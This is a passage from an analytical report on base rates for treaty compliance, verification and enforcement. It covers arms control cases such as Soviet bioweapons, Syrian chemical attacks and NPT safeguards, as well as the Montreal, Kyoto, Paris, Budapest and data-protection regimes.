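These ranges should replace both P(C) and P(E) in the chain. The studies behind them compare all of a treaty's members, including those that broke the rules, with other states, so the ranges already reflect non-compliance. A forecaster who puts P(C) at 60 per cent and the overall chance of an effect at 20 per cent implies that P(E) is about 33 per cent (0.20 / 0.60). Multiplying the 20 per cent by 60 per cent would count non-compliance twice. The division is approximate, since a treaty can also change the behaviour of a state that does not fully comply.

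The wording of a forecasting question can matter more than any of these adjustments. If the question asks whether a study will find a statistically significant benefit, the answer depends on both the treaty's effect and the study's power. If a treaty has a 20 per cent chance of producing a real five-point effect, and the study has 19 per cent power to detect it, the chance of a significant positive result is only about 6 per cent, and a third of that comes from false positives.

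## Compliance and verification in arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. For each, they judge whether states held back in developing, building, deploying or using the weapon. They count restraint whatever its cause, so their table records compliance more than effectiveness.

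Thirty of the 44 cases date from 1868 or later and rest on rules that the table marks as legally binding. The tally below follows the paper's wording. It counts cases the paper calls "generally" or "largely" successful as successful with exceptions, and cases it calls mixed or overtaken by technology as mixed. Each case is a weapon or practice, so it may cover several treaties.

| Outcome | Cases | Number |
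|---|---|---|
| Successful | Expanding bullets; poison; weapons in Antarctica; weapons on the moon; nuclear weapons on the seabed; weapons of mass destruction in space; nuclear-free zones; environmental warfare; fragments invisible to X-rays; numbers of nuclear weapons; blinding lasers | 11 |
| Successful with exceptions | Chemical and bacteriological warfare (1925); nuclear tests; nuclear proliferation; biological weapons; chemical weapons (1993); landmines (1997); cluster munitions | 7 |
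| Mixed | Small exploding bullets; weapons causing needless injury; incendiary weapons | 3 |
| Short-lived | Bombs dropped from balloons; size of navies | 2 |
| Collapsed | Missile defences; intermediate-range missiles; conventional forces in Europe | 3 |
| Failed | Gas shells (1899); bombing of undefended cities; submarine warfare; landmines (1980 rules) | 4 |

The first two rows give a success rate of 18 in 30, or 60 per cent, which is too high for a forecast made in December 2026. New START has since expired, so the limits on nuclear weapons belong with the collapsed cases. States have also left the landmine and cluster munition bans so that they can have those weapons again, which is a fair reason to class both bans as mixed.

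Many of the remaining successes required states to give up little. Eight of the 30 cases concern weapons or places with low military value, namely small exploding bullets, expanding bullets, poison, weapons causing needless injury, undetectable fragments, Antarctica, the moon and the seabed. Excluding these eight is a judgement based mostly on the paper's descriptions. Blinding lasers and environmental warfare stay in the sample because Scharre and Lamberth think both would be useful to an army.

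| Rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As coded in 2022 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Nuclear limits moved to collapsed | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| Landmine and cluster bans also moved to mixed | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Eight low-value cases also removed | 9 of 22 | 41% |

With a uniform prior, the last row gives an estimate of 42 per cent (95 per cent interval 23 to 61). Removing the low-value cases without updating any codings would give 12 of 22, or 55 per cent, which is five percentage points below the original rate. Updating the codings alone lowers the original rate by ten points.

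The success rate rises again if a treaty counts as a success once it has limited arsenals for ten years, whatever happened later. This is the better rule for a question with a ten-year horizon. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited fleets for 14 years, and the missile defence treaty lasted almost 30 years. Adding the naval limits and the three collapsed cases to the original 18 successes gives 22 of 30, or 73 per cent.

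### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain these outcomes with two criteria. Arms control is desirable to a state when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately, or threatens to upset a military balance or social order. Usefulness matters most, so a ban on gas has got much further than one on nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but which the states that have them consider irreplaceable.

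The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it in practice, whether they can see that others are following it, and how many of them have to agree. Clear rules, such as "no gas", matter because rivals need to recognise the same line. The old rules on submarines and bombing allowed some attacks and forbade others, and they broke down once war made the distinctions inconvenient. The table supports this point. Four of the 30 cases regulate how armies may use a weapon they are free to keep (bombing of cities, submarines, incendiaries and the 1980 landmine rules), and none succeeded.

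Having few parties seems to make a demanding agreement easier to reach, but it also lets one government end it. All three sets of limits between Washington and Moscow, on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and nuclear arsenals, restrained both powers for many years, and all three have ended.

The paper also concludes that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. Of the seven modern cases without binding rules, four (57 per cent) were successful by the same standard, compared with 60 per cent of the binding ones. But two of those four were tacit American-Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, and a third was Germany's withdrawal of the sawback bayonet in the First World War. The rate for informal restraint is probably too high, because historians notice tacit restraint when it happens but nobody lists the occasions when it could have happened and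 didn't.

More generally, the criteria come from the same cases they explain, so a forecaster can't treat the table as an independent test of them. It is easy to decide after the ban that blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful, though the paper itself describes it as odd that states ban blinding a soldier but permit killing him. The criteria are still a good checklist for a new treaty.

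### How many agreements provide for checks

Tefera and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database by their strongest form of oversight. Under the strongest form, outside inspectors or the other parties can verify what a state does. Under the next, states report on themselves, and under the weakest, they can only consult one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight.

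*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in the same database, but they appear in only 31 agreements, about a quarter of the total.

Tefera and colleagues count seventeen agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. They argue that inspection needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this moment passed. The collapse is real, but the zero for the 2000s depends on how agreements are coded. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Central Asian states signed a nuclear-free-zone treaty in 2006 that requires its members to accept enhanced international inspections. Tefera and colleagues may have excluded it because it relies on an existing inspectorate. The fall in verified agreements also means less if states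 were concluding fewer agreements of every kind.

States can sometimes detect violations of an agreement that has no formal oversight. The 1922 naval treaty had no verification clause, perhaps because any navy could see its rivals building battleships. Similarly, the use of expanding bullets can be detected from the wounds they cause. Inspectors matter most when a weapon is easy to hide and its production looks like civilian work.

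Miars and colleagues scored treaties' verification provisions on a scale of 100 to test whether more dangerous weapons get stronger checks. Treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones. In the score, the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, while automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life cycle each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means, such as spy satellites, have lower weights.

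| Agreement | Score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended by withdrawal |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | Defunct |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

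Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since two equal rivals can each insist on seeing what the other has. The status column shows that the four agreements with the strongest checks have all ended, while the three with the weakest are still in force. Inspection probably didn't cause the failures. States ask for intrusive inspection when they distrust each other and the weapon matters to them, which is also when they are most tempted to abandon a treaty. A forecaster should therefore not expect strong verification to make a treaty last.

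### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The next three cases show what happened when members broke the rules. Dates and figures without a named source are the generally published ones.

The Soviet Union was a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own bioweapons programme after signing. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and hid much of the weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for military use.

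In April 1979, four years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged that explanation in March 1980 but had no right to visit the plant, and some American scientists still found the meat explanation plausible in 1988. The first detailed evidence from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

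Moscow faced very few consequences. Britain and the United States complained privately to Gorbachev, which led to visits to four sites in January 1991. A further agreement in 1992 was meant to open more, but Russia's military laboratories stayed closed and the visits stopped within a few years. The convention's only formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. Doubts about Russia's compliance have persisted. Russia was the only country that the State Department's 2018 compliance report covered under the convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the department was still raising concerns five years later.

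Inspections might well have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. But if Soviet officials believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, inspections of the United States would have removed one of their reasons for cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said he had assumed that the Americans were hiding one until he toured their old facilities in December 1991.

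Scharre and Lamberth code the convention as generally successful with some exceptions. That is fair if judged by the number of states that complied. But the main exception was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, and it ran for the treaty's first 17 years. Coding the case as mixed would lower the last success rate above from 41 to 36 per cent.

### Chemical weapons, declared and undeclared

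The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the best examples of states complying with a costly obligation under inspection. It has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. Both missed the April 2007 deadline and the longest extension the convention allowed, to 2012, but other members let them continue as long as they reported their progress.

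The inspectors could count only what states had declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which left the country by June 2014. By then its forces had begun dropping chlorine on villages. In September 2014, about five months after the first attacks, an OPCW mission confirmed that chlorine was being used as a weapon, but it had no mandate to identify who was using it. In August 2016 a joint UN-OPCW team found the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks, and in 2017 it found the government responsible for a new sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

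The United States hit a Syrian airbase with missiles three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck Syria again in April 2018, this time with Britain and France. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks. The government that replaced Assad in December 2024 has promised to give up whatever chemical weapons remain.

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Soviet-developed Novichok group. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison within about six weeks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats, but Russia remained a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

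Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so, even over Syria. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies carry out only 21 per cent of the mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal data, but 9 of the 13 that verify a challenged activity. States therefore seem to want neutral inspectors when they expect an accusation. However, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to call for challenge inspections when the violator is backed by a great power. A clause on challenge inspections therefore deserves little weight in a forecast unless some state is likely to use it.

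### Nuclear safeguards

The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify the accounts by counting, weighing, sampling and filming. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case in about 50 years in which a state diverted enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards.

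States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities. Seven members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have pursued nuclear weapons while in the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. By Baker's account, standard safeguards missed the hidden work in every case but North Korea's. Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) detected one of the four most prominent cases. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, the head of the IAEA team in Iraq found "a whole, new area" of the Tuwaitha research centre after the 1991 Gulf War, although his colleagues had been inspecting the centre for years.

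The failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors request access to nearly any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it, and inspectors did find traces of its undeclared work. That success is encouraging, but one case can't establish a detection rate. Inspectors also depend heavily on tips, and they learned about secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence agencies.

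North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until April 1992. Within a few months, inspectors found that, starting in 1989, it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its exit. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the explosion.

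The test ban organisation's sensors have detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but they can't show everything that matters about the weapons. Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026) still treats it as unknown whether the country has mastered gas boosting, a technique for making warheads smaller and more powerful.

Iran's secret enrichment programme began around 1985 and stayed hidden from inspectors for about 17 years. A dissident group publicly revealed two sites in August 2002, though Baker thinks American intelligence had probably told the IAEA first. The Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. The 2015 nuclear deal then limited enrichment under close inspection, until the United States left it in 2018. That year Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive, which revealed further facilities unknown to the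 IAEA, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank opposed to the deal. The Stimson Center recounts that Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and reduced its cooperation with inspectors.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. More strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since June 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The strikes punished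 Iran far more severely than any sanction, but left the agency knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium than before.

### Rates of detection and punishment

The table below adds Russia's banned intermediate-range missile to the main cases. Baker estimates that the United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after the missile's development began.

| Violation | Time to discovery | First strong evidence from | UN sanctions or loss of treaty rights | Other penalty within five years of discovery |
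|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years | Defector | None | None |
| Syrian chlorine attacks | 5 months | OPCW | After 7 years | Missile strikes |
| North Korean plutonium | 3 years | IAEA | After 14 years | None |
| Iranian enrichment | 17 years | Dissidents or intelligence | After 4 years | US sanctions |
| Russian missile | 5 years | US intelligence | None | US sanctions on two manufacturers |

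Violations that injure people are discovered quickly, as in Syria and Salisbury. The four hidden programmes took between three and 17 years to discover. These cases suggest the following rates, again with a uniform prior.

| Outcome | Cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection was first to find an NPT member's weapons work | 1 of 7 | 22% | 3–53% |
| Somebody found the violation within about five years | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
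| The violator faced sanctions or strikes within five years of discovery | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
| The UN or a treaty body imposed the penalty in that time | 1 of 5 | 29% | 4–64% |

All four samples are too small to give a precise rate. The first is just large enough to suggest that standard safeguards are unlikely to catch most secret programmes. The other three consist of cases chosen because they are well documented, so they provide almost no evidence of how often an ordinary violator gets caught. Their detection rates are also biased upwards, because nobody can count violations that remain secret.

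The last row combines states with different levels of protection from penalties. Russia, the Soviet Union and Syria had a veto in the Security Council or a patron with one, and North Korea had some protection from China. None of these four cases led to UN sanctions or a loss of treaty rights within five years. Iran had weaker protection, and its case was the only one that did. For a treaty among great powers, a forecaster should put the chance of a prompt collective penalty near the bottom of the interval and expect any real punishment to come from a rival.

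These figures also give a rough value for p in the enforcement school's inequality, the chance that others detect and punish a violation. Others detected the violation within about five years and punished it within another five in only two of the five cases, Syria and Russia's missile. That gives an estimate of 43 per cent (12 to 78), but 30 per cent seems a better starting value after allowing for undetected violations. At 30 per cent, punishment would deter cheating only if the violator lost more than three times what it gained.

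## Compliance and enforcement in environmental, cybercrime and data-protection treaties

When a state broke an arms control treaty, any real punishment usually came from a rival. Environmental treaties can also deny members benefits such as trade in a controlled chemical, money for new equipment or the right to sell emission allowances. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols have such penalties, but the Paris Agreement does not. The conventions on cybercrime and personal data leave punishment to each member's own regulators and courts. Dates and figures below without a named source are the generally published ones.

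### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Each party must cut its production and consumption by fixed dates. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without checking millions of users.

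The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. The parties later changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds every party without new ratifications. The two-thirds must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

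The ten extra years for developing countries came with interim targets. These countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. So a country that was struggling would miss a target years before the 2010 deadline.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. The import ban prevented factories from escaping the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to its members. A non-party could obtain an exemption from the trade bans by showing that it was meeting the protocol's schedule.

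Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different coolant, the fund can pay for that equipment but not for the rest of the factory. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, which has approved more than $4 billion.

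The non-compliance procedure starts with the figures each party reports every year. The treaty's secretariat compares them with the party's limits and refers problems to the Implementation Committee. A party can also report itself or another party. The ten-member committee gathers information and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do, according to UNEP's *Non-compliance Procedure*. The usual response is a plan with yearly targets and help to meet them. The meeting can also issue a caution or suspend a party's rights, including trade in the chemicals and access to the fund.

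In 1995, Russia said it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, the parties restricted Russia's exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, over its objections, and donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. Without the money, the restrictions would probably have taken longer to work, if they had worked at all.

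Most of the committee's business is more routine. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that the 1,075th, in 2025, asked Armenia for more information about a change to its baseline data, so the number of recommendations is a poor measure of the number of violations. But the workload has grown. UNEP reports that in July 2025 the committee needed a two-day meeting for the first time since 2015.

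### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production after the Montreal Protocol's 2010 deadline, so the only emissions should have been slow leaks from old foam and equipment. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that emissions had instead risen. Between 2014 and 2016, they were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, above the 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

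Air samples showed that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened. Because air mixes slowly across the equator, this pointed to a new source in the north. Monitoring stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes when the wind came from eastern China, and scientists used weather models to trace the likely source. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

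Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes the region as the primary cause of the increase in emissions. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest, partly because many industrial regions have no monitoring station nearby. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to using CFC-11, which they chose largely because it was cheap.

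China's authorities responded with arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to idw, a German science news service. But inspectors found only very small amounts of banned chemicals compared with what the air measurements implied. Emissions still fell, from a world average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2018 to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the same as in 2008 to 2012, according to Science News.

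The factories had also left a stock of CFC-11 in new foam, which will leak it for decades. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) estimates that this stock was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013, which is more than two years of worldwide emissions at the 2019 rate. But it concludes that the quick response probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

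The treaty's reporting system had missed the violation, and the scientists took about five years to find it, roughly as long as it took to discover Russia's banned missile. But once the evidence was public, emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year, although the parties never formally found China in non-compliance. The Chinese government had little reason to protect small foam companies, whereas governments in the arms control cases were hiding their own programmes.

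### How much was due to cheap substitutes

The economics of CFCs were unusually favourable to a treaty. About twenty companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made roughly a quarter. The large producers could sell the replacements, so they could stay in business after a ban. Some substitutes also saved money. Hydrocarbon gases were cheaper than CFCs in spray cans, and many electronics companies found they could stop cleaning circuit boards with CFC solvents altogether.

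In the late 1980s, the US government estimated that the original Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over more than a century, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated the benefits at $1.4 trillion if the United States made the cuts alone. Even if the benefits were overestimated tenfold, they would still have exceeded the cost of acting alone.

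James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early cuts were voluntary. They studied 61 countries and found that reductions in the late 1980s followed national income and other domestic factors, much as one would expect without a binding agreement. This is good evidence that the treaty had a limited role in the first cuts in rich countries.

Cheap substitutes probably explain most of the Montreal Protocol's early speed, while its trade rules, fund and reporting probably explain much of its near-complete coverage. Consumption in developing countries was still growing in the late 1980s, and those countries had less money for new equipment and less to fear from skin cancer. The Chinese foam companies used a banned chemical because it was the cheapest option. Parties have phased out more than 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and cheap substitutes alone seem unlikely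 to have achieved that. The Protocol is a poor base rate for a treaty whose subject has thousands of producers and no good substitute.

### Kyoto's penalties

The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating industrialised country a number of emission allowances for 2008 to 2012. A country complied if

emissions ≤ allowances received + allowances and credits bought − allowances sold

so it could meet its target without cutting its own emissions that far. On this test the record was perfect. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final data for the 36 countries that took full part. Only nine, among them Japan, Spain and Switzerland, had emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine made up the difference with allowances or credits.

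Together the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. But 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", surplus allowances that existed mainly because industry in Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had collapsed after 1990, the base year. Shishlov and colleagues also estimate that the participation of the United States and Canada would have reduced the margin by 1 billion tonnes a year. They stress that neither removing the hot air nor including those two countries would alone have led to collective failure. Doing both would have left a shortfall of about 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

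All 36 countries assessed complied with Kyoto, but researchers disagree about whether it reduced emissions. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found that countries with targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. When they counted emissions by where people consumed the goods, the reduction disappeared. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared major emitters with weighted combinations of countries without targets and found very little evidence of any reduction.

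The Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee had a facilitative branch to advise governments and an enforcement branch to penalise them. For every tonne by which a country exceeded its emissions target, 1.3 tonnes would be deducted from its allowance for the next period. The penalty worked only if the country accepted a target for that period. Canada, Japan and Russia had no second target, so the deduction would not have affected them.

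The other main penalty was suspension from emissions trading, for states that did not keep proper accounts of their emissions and allowances. The enforcement branch did apply this penalty. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) lists twelve cases that the branch handled, involving eleven parties, with Ukraine involved twice. At least six cases led to suspension, of Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania. The legal scholar Zahar notes that most of the early cases concerned faults in national institutions that governments soon repaired. Greece lost its trading rights on 17 April 2008 and recovered them on 13 November, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Croatia took more than two years to recover its rights.

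Suspension probably worked because several of these countries had surplus allowances to sell. It would have had less effect on a country with nothing to trade.

In the last case, Liechtenstein held enough allowances and credits to cover its emissions for 2013 to 2020 but did not cancel them by the deadline. It cancelled them on 9 September 2025, and the enforcement branch closed the case the next day, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025). The branch expected no further work and suggested that governments consider whether to abolish the committee. Two of the branch's seats had been empty since 2019 because nobody had nominated a candidate, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2024).

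### Late plans under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a national climate plan every five years and to report on its progress. A party has no legal duty to achieve the target it sets. A committee can ask about missing plans and reports and offer help, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner", according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025).

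The latest plans were due on 10 February 2025. By early April, 171 parties had submitted nothing and another six had submitted late, so at least 177 of 195 (91 per cent) missed the deadline. The table shows how the number of parties yet to submit fell. The total number of parties drops to 194 because the United States left in January 2026.

| Date | Parties without a new plan | Share |
|---|---|---|
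| 4 April 2025 | 171 of 195 | 88% |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 of 195 | 84% |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 of 194 | 28% |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 of 194 | 23% |
| 9 November 2026 | 31 of 194 | 16% |

The March and July 2026 figures come from UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The latest figure is based on UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which was prepared for the COP31 climate summit in Antalya and counts 163 parties with new plans. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the summit ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", but that does not affect the count.

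All parties had to submit progress reports by 31 December 2024, except the poorest countries and small island states, which may report at their discretion. In April 2025, 37 parties still owed at least one report. By July 2026, the number had fallen to 14 of 119. Twelve parties with missing plans or reports had never answered the committee's messages. The committee could not agree on whether to name them and postponed the decision to its next meeting.

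C2ES, an American climate think tank, writes that the Paris Agreement's compliance committee found 208 parties in breach in 2025. The agreement has fewer than 200 parties, so the figure evidently adds the 171 missing plans to the 37 missing sets of reports. Some countries appear in both groups. Fifty-nine of these cases were still open in the summer of 2026, so 72 per cent had closed without any penalty. The committee's reminders may have helped, but many governments were preparing plans anyway and timed them for the annual summits.

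When a treaty requires reports but sets no penalties, forecasts should give a country a much lower probability of meeting the deadline than of submitting eventually. The Paris Agreement record suggests about 10 per cent for submitting on time and 85 per cent for submitting within two years, with lower figures for countries in political turmoil or armed conflict.

The content of the plans is less encouraging than their number. A UN review of 154 plans, covering 71 per cent of global emissions, found that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported in October. Scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 per cent. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research group, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under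 current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The two projections are close because the targets, taken together, require little beyond what governments are already doing, which Downs and his colleagues would call a shallow agreement.

The draft for Antalya was more favourable, noting that some projections made before 2015 exceeded 4°C of warming. The fall in projected warming is real, but comparing projections from before and after 2015 attributes all of it to the treaty, even though solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became far cheaper over the same years. Paris has kept many more countries in a common reporting system than Kyoto did, which has some value. Penalties for missed targets would probably have led governments to choose weaker targets or stay out.

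### What the Budapest committee can measure

Parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime meet as the Cybercrime Convention Committee. The committee assesses the implementation of a few articles at a time. It sends governments a questionnaire about their laws and practice, compares the answers and adopts a report with recommendations. It cannot penalise a government that ignores the recommendations.

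The committee's 2014 assessment of mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one country obtains evidence from another, found that replies typically took six to 24 months. Police often gave up on requests and on the investigations that depended on them. The convention lets a state ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares the formal request, but this doesn't give investigators the data. Delays in mutual legal assistance were a major reason for the convention's second protocol.

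By the Council of Europe's own figures, about a third of the world's states had criminal offences broadly in line with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in 2013. Ten years later about two-thirds did, nearly twice the number of parties to the convention. Some governments use the text as a model without joining, so comparing members with non-members would understate its influence. But most countries would have needed laws against hacking by the 2020s even without a convention.

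Neither measure shows whether crime has fallen. Suppose a country suffers 10,000 attacks a year and victims report 10 per cent of them. If a new law and a trained police unit raise reporting to 30 per cent, recorded crime nearly triples even if attacks fall by a few hundred. Attackers may also be in countries that don't cooperate at all.

Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang (2017) avoided the problem of reporting by using internet traffic data. They studied denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic, in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Attacks fell by at least 11.8 per cent in countries that enforced the convention. They found no similar effect in countries that had made a reservation about international cooperation, which suggests that cooperation mattered more than the new offences. But they also found signs that attackers had moved on to targets in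 other countries, so the worldwide reduction must have been smaller. The data cover one kind of attack, from the convention's early years, and may be of little use for understanding ransomware today.

### Convention 108 and European fines

Convention 108 on personal data has a committee that advises governments and interprets the text but cannot punish anyone. The convention requires each party to provide "appropriate sanctions and remedies" in its own law. In practice, people who think a company or ministry has misused their data complain to the national data-protection authority, which can investigate, and then go to court if necessary.

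In Europe, the European Court of Human Rights also helps enforce Convention 108. It hears cases under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but uses Convention 108 to interpret the right to private life. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), it ruled that Britain could not keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. Parliament changed the law four years later. Russia and eight countries in Africa and Latin America, which make up nine of the 55 parties to Convention 108, are outside the court's jurisdiction, so enforcement there depends on the national authority and courts alone.

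The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much more demanding. It applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines by January 2025. The largest, €1.2 billion, was against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Companies often appeal, so governments have collected less than the announced total.

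Fines of that size do not guarantee a lasting change. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology companies, which often receive visitors' data, fell by 15 per cent in the week after the regulation took effect in May 2018, but returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. The researchers suggest that websites may have expected strict enforcement at first and relaxed when it did not come. The early drop, which came before the large fines, is therefore a poor guide to the regulation's effect.

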